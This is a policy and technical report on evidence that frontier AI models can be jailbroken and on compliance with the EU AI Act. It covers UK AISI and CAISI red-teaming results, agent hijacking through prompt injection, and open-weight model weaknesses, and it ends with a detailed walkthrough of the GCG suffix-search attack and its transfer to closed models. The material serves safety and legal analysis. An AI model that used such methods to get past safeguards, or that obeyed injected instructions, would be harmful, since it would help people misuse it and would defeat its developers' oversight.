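# Evidence that every frontier AI model can be jailbroken, and what it means for compliance with EU law

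## What a jailbreak is and which legal duties it touches

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. Most research on jailbreaks concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and in particular frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Jailbreaks matter legally because the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, requires some companies to make their AI systems resilient against manipulation and requires the developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they pose.

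A harmless example shows how a jailbreak works. Suppose a bookseller offers a chatbot whose developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for the marking key to a school exam on the same novel, and the chatbot writes one that names the murderer. The customer got the information by asking for it in a form that the training had not covered, without breaking into a server or changing any code. Governments worry about jailbreaks that produce information that would help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

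The survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives a formal version. An attacker has a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* and sends *T*(*P*) instead, and the model returns a response *R*. A judge, which may be a person or another program, then compares *R* with *P* and returns true or false. The judge uses *P* rather than *T*(*P*) because the disguised request may bear little resemblance to what the attacker wants. In the bookshop example, the judge would check whether the exam key names the murderer.

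Researchers calculate the attack success rate from the judge's verdicts, and the result depends heavily on whether they count requests or attempts. Suppose an attacker tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and gets 90 forbidden answers, spread across 60 of the requests. The attack success rate is 60% if the researcher counts requests and 9% if the researcher counts attempts.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. Testers set the threshold differently. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), required success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, used the term for techniques that override safeguards across a range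 of harmful request categories. The institute also cautioned that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that its answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it.

### Prompt injection and ordinary errors

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a CV, to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. For instance, a job applicant might hide text in a CV to move up an automated ranking. The employer running the software has asked for nothing improper and may never see the text.

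*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants content that the model's own safety training would withhold. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions from the application or the user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. This usage is broader than the one above, since it includes text that a user types directly to override an application's rules. The paper calls the hidden kind "indirect". One attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection, but each can also occur alone. If an attacker gets a customer-service bot to recommend a competitor, that is only an injection. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model, with no application around it, is only a jailbreak.

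*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the AI Act treats unintentional faults under robustness and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity. Unintentional faults include a chatbot inventing a court case, or a diagnostic model becoming less accurate after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. The paper places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity.

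### One request, several layers

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the growing use of defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that if one fails, that failure does not by itself cause harm. The customer's request for an exam key would pass through the layers roughly as follows.

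The message first goes through an input classifier, a separate model whose only task is to detect and block requests for forbidden content. A jailbreak gets past this layer when the classifier labels such a request as harmless.

The message then reaches the main model, which should decline because of its refusal training. An attacker has defeated this training once the model starts to write the answer. Some developers also run a monitor that reads the model's reasoning before the model answers.

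Next, an output classifier checks what the model has written. Disguising the question helps less here, because the answer contains the murderer's name however the customer phrased the request. To get past the classifier, the answer has to convey the information in a form it does not recognise.

Account monitoring works over days or weeks. Software or staff may notice that one customer has requested exam keys to forty detective novels, and close the account. By then the model has given the first answers, so monitoring mostly limits repetition. Attackers can evade it by avoiding notice or by returning under another name.

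A report that someone has "jailbroken" a model can mean quite different things. A researcher who tests a model without classifiers learns whether its refusal training holds, but little about whether the same technique would work on the finished product. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For them the difference largely disappears, because anyone running a private copy can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can also retrain the model.

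### Why learned refusals can fail

Developers train a model to refuse by collecting requests it should decline, showing it suitable refusals, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to refuse requests of that sort. This produces a tendency to refuse, rather than a written rule that an engineer could inspect and prove correct. The developers hope the tendency will extend from a finite set of examples to all the other requests the model should decline.

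Refusal training mostly extends to ordinary users' requests, because they resemble the training examples. An attacker looks for inputs that don't. Damianakis and Psounis describe the attacker's problem as finding, among all possible texts, the one most likely to produce the forbidden result. The developer's tests measure only how the model behaves on the prompts they contain, so a model that refuses 99.9% of those prompts may still answer some other prompt nearly every time.

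It is impossible to test every input to a language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token inputs at about 10^250. By comparison, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in a large automated campaign.

That number somewhat overstates the defender's difficulty, since nearly all of those inputs are gibberish. Damianakis and Psounis argue that effective injections follow fairly few recurring strategies, many of which also appear in jailbreaks. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public injection contests succeeded. A developer who trains against a strategy, and not just against the wording of known attacks, may stop many attacks. However, Damianakis and Psounis also found that attackers in one of those contests favoured the kinds of attack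 that common test sets underrepresent, as one would expect of people who adapt to a defence.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises earlier research that traced jailbreaks to two causes. First, developers train a model both to carry out tasks and to observe safety limits, and an input can set the first aim against the second. Second, safety training may fail to generalise to all the areas where the model is capable. General training covers a huge range of languages, formats and styles, but the refusal examples cover only part of that range. The bookshop chatbot could write exam keys, but its training had not covered the fact that an exam key can give away an ending. Safety classifiers are also learned models and have the same weakness, although their narrower task is easier to train for.

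### Systems and models in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, 2025, last updated October 2026). Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines the provider, who has most of the duties, as whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name.

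A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in the Act. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples of these uses. Article 15, which requires resilience against manipulation, applies only to high-risk systems. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, and requires their providers to evaluate them and mitigate risks. A company that builds a product on its own model can have both sets of duties, because under Recital 97 the rules for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

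General conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses, so many frontier chatbots are not high-risk systems by themselves. But a firm that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants changes its intended purpose, which can make it high-risk. The firm may then take on the duties of a provider.

The Commission may also define high-risk systems more broadly than chatbot companies would like. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it proposed to treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing contradicted it. The law firm DLA Piper discussed ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) and concluded that the draft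 in effect presumes broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups objected during the consultation. The guidelines would not bind a court even in final form.

The rules for models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Those for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the EU added ChatGPT to the list of services under stricter scrutiny on 31 August 2026 because of its number of users (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

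### From jailbreaks to non-compliance

Put together, the technical findings and the legal duties suggest a short argument:

1. Attackers can jailbreak every frontier model.
2. EU law requires resilience to manipulation.
3. A model that attackers can jailbreak is not resilient.
4. Therefore no provider of a frontier model can truthfully claim to comply with EU law.

Each step is open to dispute. The claim that every frontier model can be jailbroken has strong support from the AI Security Institute, which found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but FAR.AI found none in two of the four models it reported on in July 2026. FAR.AI may have missed universal jailbreaks in those two models, and future models may not be vulnerable even though past ones were. The results also depend heavily on what counted as a successful jailbreak, which safeguards were switched on, and how much time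 and money the attackers had.

The legal premise is broader than the AI Act. Article 15 requires resilience only of high-risk systems, and it will not apply for at least another year. Article 55 imposes duties to evaluate and mitigate, but whether these amount to a resilience requirement is open to interpretation. It is also unclear whether Article 15, which concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", covers jailbreaks of a chatbot, since the person responsible is usually its own user.

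The third premise treats resilience as something a model either has or lacks. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. They argue that complex models cannot be expected to resist every type of attack, since nobody can foresee all of them and attackers adapt to each defence. On that reading, a single successful jailbreak does not settle whether a system is resilient. A critic could reply that "resilient" means very little if a system still counts as resilient after an easy, well-known technique has jailbroken it. The disagreement would then be about how much effort an attack must take, and how much harm it must make possible, before it counts against the provider.

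The three premises alone do not establish the conclusion. The evidence is largely about models, but the duty of resilience applies to systems. Compliance also depends on which duties apply to a provider. The provider of a chatbot outside the high-risk category might meet all of its obligations even if people can jailbreak the chatbot.

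## What government institutes found when they attacked frontier models

The broadest evidence that attackers can defeat frontier safeguards comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which attacks AI systems with their developers' cooperation. After two years of testing, UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

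The testers pose as malicious users. They start from requests that the company's own policies forbid, in areas such as biological misuse and hacking, and look for an attack that makes the model answer them. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal only if it succeeded on a set share of requests. UK AISI emphasised the quality of the answers, and its jailbreaks extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on behalf of UK AISI's testing team, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps working throughout a harmful project needing many exchanges with the model, and a single toxic reply would not count.

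### Testing alongside the companies

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the report, the institute tests systems before and after their release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a cycle that ran from May to August 2025, in which the institute's testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

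OpenAI gave the testers access that an ordinary attacker would lack, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts.

The collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. For ChatGPT Agent alone, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched before release. Testing the model by itself would have missed some of the weaknesses, which lay in how OpenAI had configured the product. These let malicious material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

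Anthropic gave similar access to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's safety classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time and practise on an unprotected model before trying better-protected versions. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness involved.

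CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 concerned a different danger, an outsider attacking the product's user. Its experts found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought other security measures made them useless to an attacker. They then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that takes control of an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions). The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

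### What "every system" covers

UK AISI's finding is strong evidence about the systems it attacked, because its testers succeeded every time and one success is enough to show that a system can be jailbroken. Whether the result extends to other systems depends partly on which ones the institute chose. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, but that figure covers all its research, including capability tests, and is not the number it jailbroke. The institute does not name the models or companies, but the companies have reported that its targets included GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the classifiers on recent Claude models.

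The institute tested leading systems in voluntary partnerships with their developers, so the sample was not random. Companies that let a government institute attack their models are probably among those that spend the most on safeguards. If so, the systems it has not tested are more likely to have weaker safeguards than stronger ones. The finding also covers only models released up to October 2025.

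In some tests, UK AISI received a model before release or with safeguards different from the public version's. OpenAI said that some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for malicious users to reach without the same access and expertise. Developers repaired many of the weaknesses after the tests. The results therefore don't show that every product on sale had a working universal jailbreak that the public could use.

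Testing with privileged access is sensible, though, because a small team with a few weeks has to simulate a much larger number of attackers with no deadline, and the access makes up some of the difference. A company that tested only with ordinary accounts would learn how long its safeguards lasted against one team, but less about where they were weak.

A model that answers a forbidden request does not necessarily enable someone to cause harm. The institute's remark about accuracy means that the jailbreaks did not make the model's answers vague or wrong, but it does not show that a novice could act on them. UK AISI studies that question separately. In one experiment, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8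 to 7.9). This is evidence that the information can help, although making a weapon takes much more than a feasible written protocol. Neither the jailbreak tests nor studies like this one measure how often criminals succeed.

### Hours of expert effort

UK AISI often measures a safeguard by how long an expert needs to break it. Its main comparison tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the earlier system, but over seven hours and a new universal jailbreak to break the later one. The later attack took about 40 times as much effort and performed similarly.

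The institute credits this progress to extra layers of defence. Several companies had improved their safety training, added monitors that read conversations in real time, and become quicker at finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. Davies said six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak.

The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, and it measured whether the systems complied with requests, not harm. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. If a public jailbreak had existed for the later system, the same expert might have broken it in minutes too.

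UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack, but a novice can reuse one that somebody else has published. The seven hours were spent discovering the attack, which one person has to do only once. Until the developer repairs the weakness, reusing the attack may take about as long as the 10 minutes in the earlier test. Quick repair is therefore a large part of why a hard-to-find jailbreak is less dangerous than an easy one.

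Measuring an attack in hours also leaves out some of the difficulties a real attacker would face. By the end of the 2025 collaboration with OpenAI, developing a universal attack on the full moderation system set off a large number of warnings. The testers could continue because account bans were disabled, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account and had to start again with another.

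The hours are also not comparable over time, because attackers learn. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had also developed more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours of work in 2025 may therefore achieve more than seven hours did a year earlier. If so, a constant number of hours would mean that defences had kept pace with better attackers, and a fall would not necessarily mean that a company had become careless.

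### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, now mainly against safeguards on hacking. Before releasing GPT-5.5 that April, OpenAI red-teamed its advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder reported that UK AISI's experts nevertheless developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many exchanges. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

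The six hours were for requests about hacking, which had been less well defended than biological misuse. The similar times, six hours here and seven in the earlier comparison, therefore do not show that safeguards had failed to improve.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the automated search used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made fixes.

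That 0% applies to one known attack. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently without loss of ability. The institute again had privileged access, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak by launch. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

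The result weakens OpenAI's account of its defences. The company worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed a new jailbreak, the attack would take more effort and the model would perform worse. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, and the institute found one in each round. OpenAI could still fall back on account monitoring.

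GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI classed it as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. These figures cover only the model's refusals, which are one layer of the product's defences.

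OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers attacks on the model together with its other safeguards. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI introduced measures against them. The company wrote that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist "for any deep learning based model", and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover. This is a significant concession from a developer with a commercial interest in appearing secure, but it is a prediction, and FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks in two models in July 2026 leaves room to doubt it.

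### Why results differ so much

Davies suggested that jailbreaks are trivial in some cases and have become very hard in others, depending on the company, the request and the kind of access. A person following the news could easily come away with either impression.

Davies said that, of the recent models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. UK AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences, and to which products they protect with the most advanced ones. A company that has strong safeguards may therefore still sell a model without them.

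The type of request made an even larger difference. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some extra safeguards, such as dedicated monitoring models, cover only one kind of misuse. Even for misuse that safeguards covered, the institute found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

Models are easier to defend on subjects with few innocent uses. A company can block most questions about spreading a dangerous pathogen with little inconvenience to its customers, but a question about a security flaw could come from an engineer who wants to repair it or a criminal who wants to exploit it. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, though the percentages are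 only roughly comparable because the sets differ.

More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust to attack, as Davies acknowledged, but the effect was small beside the 40-fold difference in effort. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In a linear fit, capability accounted for a little under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

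The calculation is limited because GPQA is only one measure of capability and the attacks came from a single competition about AI agents. The result also does not prove that investment causes robustness. The institute bases its explanation largely on what its staff have seen while working with companies. The explanation is plausible because the improvements they measured came after companies had added specific safeguards. Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a strong model understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, the user and the main model can communicate without the monitor understanding them.

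### Open-weight models

Defenders have made the least progress with open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without monitoring and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

One promising response UK AISI mentions is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skill, which would leave less for an attacker to unlock. The evidence is early, and it is still unclear how precisely developers can remove a harmful ability without losing useful ones.

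CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering security, capability and cost. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

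CAISI ran these tests to carry out a policy of the Trump administration, whose commerce secretary presented the results as showing American dominance over "adversary AI". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the vendors' own services, which leaves out any filters DeepSeek places around its product. The gap is so large that this set-up is unlikely to explain all of it, but the percentages describe the downloadable models better than they describe DeepSeek's own chatbot.

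A test from outside government suggests that DeepSeek's next flagship did little to close the gap. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests related to hacking, then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. It also resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks in CAISI's tests. When CAISI's automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight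 models but less well than closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did worse when the requests did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks of up to 300 turns each, and it never refused, so no jailbreak was needed. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate on openly criminal requests and still give almost unrestricted help to someone who presents the same kind of work as a technical exercise. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, with or without a jailbreak. As in UK AISI's comparison, these tests measured compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct.

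CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. For an open-weight model, this fairly represents what a determined user would face. If anything, it understates the risk of misuse, because CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals. CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

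In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes limited testing in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes gave the model initial access to it.

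### Safeguards that buy time

Experts can break the safeguards on closed models within hours, and open-weight models have few safeguards that last. UK AISI says safeguards are still useful because they can delay misuse, even if they cannot prevent it.

The argument is that better algorithms and more efficient use of computing power steadily lower the cost of building a model with any given ability. Many developers will later be able to produce a dangerous ability that only a few companies can produce today, and some of them will add weak safeguards or none. Protecting the leading models can therefore delay cheap, widespread malicious use but not prevent it permanently. The institute calls the time between defenders learning of an ability and malicious users being able to exploit it an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can introduce rules and institutions can prepare.

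OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify the broad release of GPT-5.6. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders a chance to secure their systems first. OpenAI added that this chance may shrink as offensive abilities improve.

The buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough, which depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 then matched the overall capabilities of a six-month-old model, and in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

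These figures measure average performance, and the most dangerous abilities may spread more slowly. On 41 tasks based on vulnerabilities in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test. In July 2026, safeguards on the leading models were therefore still restricting access to an ability that people could not get by downloading a model.

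A few months is enough time for a software company to fix a known flaw. It may not be enough to introduce screening of orders for synthetic genes, which requires laboratories and suppliers to change how they work. Transformer gave this screening as an example of a protection that society is adopting too slowly. The buffer also protects less against skilled attackers than against novices, because a team that can find its own universal jailbreak can use the leading model immediately. The case for imperfect safeguards is strongest where most potential attackers lack that skill and the developer fixes a jailbreak before it spreads.

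## Gradient-based suffix search and adaptive attacks

UK AISI measured how many hours of expert work its jailbreaks took. A program that finds jailbreaks automatically would save much of that work. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented one that defeated the safety training of several leading chatbots of the time. Until then, people had written most jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches had largely failed against models with safety training.

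The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) method leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a short string of text, called a suffix, after it. The suffix often looks like nonsense to a person, but GCG selects it because it makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

### How the search works

GCG targets only the first words of the reply. Zou and colleagues found that once a model has started with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, it usually goes on to answer. They included the restatement because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "Sure" to a different request, such as telling a joke, which would not help the attacker.

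Let *r* be the request, *s* the suffix and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ the tokens of the agreeing opening. A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole opening is a product:

*p*(*y* | *r*, *s*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *r*, *s*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *r*, *s*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *r*, *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The program looks for the suffix that gives the lowest loss:

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *r*, *s*)

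A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin with those words.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can darken a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between one token and another. However, the model represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. The attack program treats those entries as if they could vary smoothly and calculates the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if another token replaced the current one. One calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position.

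These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on suffixes from the shortlist and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The suffix consists of three placeholder tokens, A B C, and the vocabulary has ten tokens, so there are 27 possible single swaps. The model currently begins by agreeing with a probability of 0.10%, which is a loss of 6.9. The gradient suggests three swaps:

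| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss | Actual probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.08% |
| B → E | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.50% |
| C → F | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.20% |

The gradient predicted that swapping A → D would help, but that swap would make the attack slightly worse. The program keeps B → E, and the next round starts from A E C. The probability has risen fivefold but is still tiny, so the search needs many rounds.

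Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes and ran the search for 500 rounds. In each round, the program shortlisted 256 replacements for every position, picked 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random and tested them. One suffix therefore took 256,000 tests. To make a suffix universal, they added the losses for 25 requests and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They could add losses from several models in the same way.

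It is unclear how much the gradient contributes. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and replaced the candidates selected using the gradient with random ones. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. These were prompt injections, and the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. Both versions also chose among candidates using the model's loss, which an attacker usually cannot calculate for a closed model.

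### Success on open and closed models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests. They optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B, an open model with fairly weak safety training, and on 84% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method that fixes in advance which position to change, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

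Companies keep the weights of closed models secret, so an outsider cannot calculate their gradients. An attacker can, however, find a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model that played no part in the search. Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, made a fourth by joining the three together, and tried them on closed models with 388 requests. The figures are shares of requests:

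| Closed model | Request alone | Best of the three short suffixes | At least one of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

PaLM 2's figures are somewhat inflated in comparison, because the researchers collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any reply complied. Claude 2's figures may understate its vulnerability, because the chat interface appeared to filter some requests before the model saw them.

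Early studies also tended to use loose criteria for success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed Zou and colleagues' scoring, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry", so even gibberish would have counted. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this method with using a language model to judge whether the reply was actually harmful. With the language model as judge, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 62.6% for one small model and from 68.7% to 39.9% for another.

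Transfer was also less reliable than the first results suggested. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the attack on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes transferred especially badly to models that were trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, which was already the usual method at large companies. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not even work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version.

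### Why a suffix works on a model it was not made for

Zou and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on a copy often work on the original. This would explain why GPT-3.5 did worst, but not the results for PaLM 2. The second is that models trained on similar text might come to share weaknesses.

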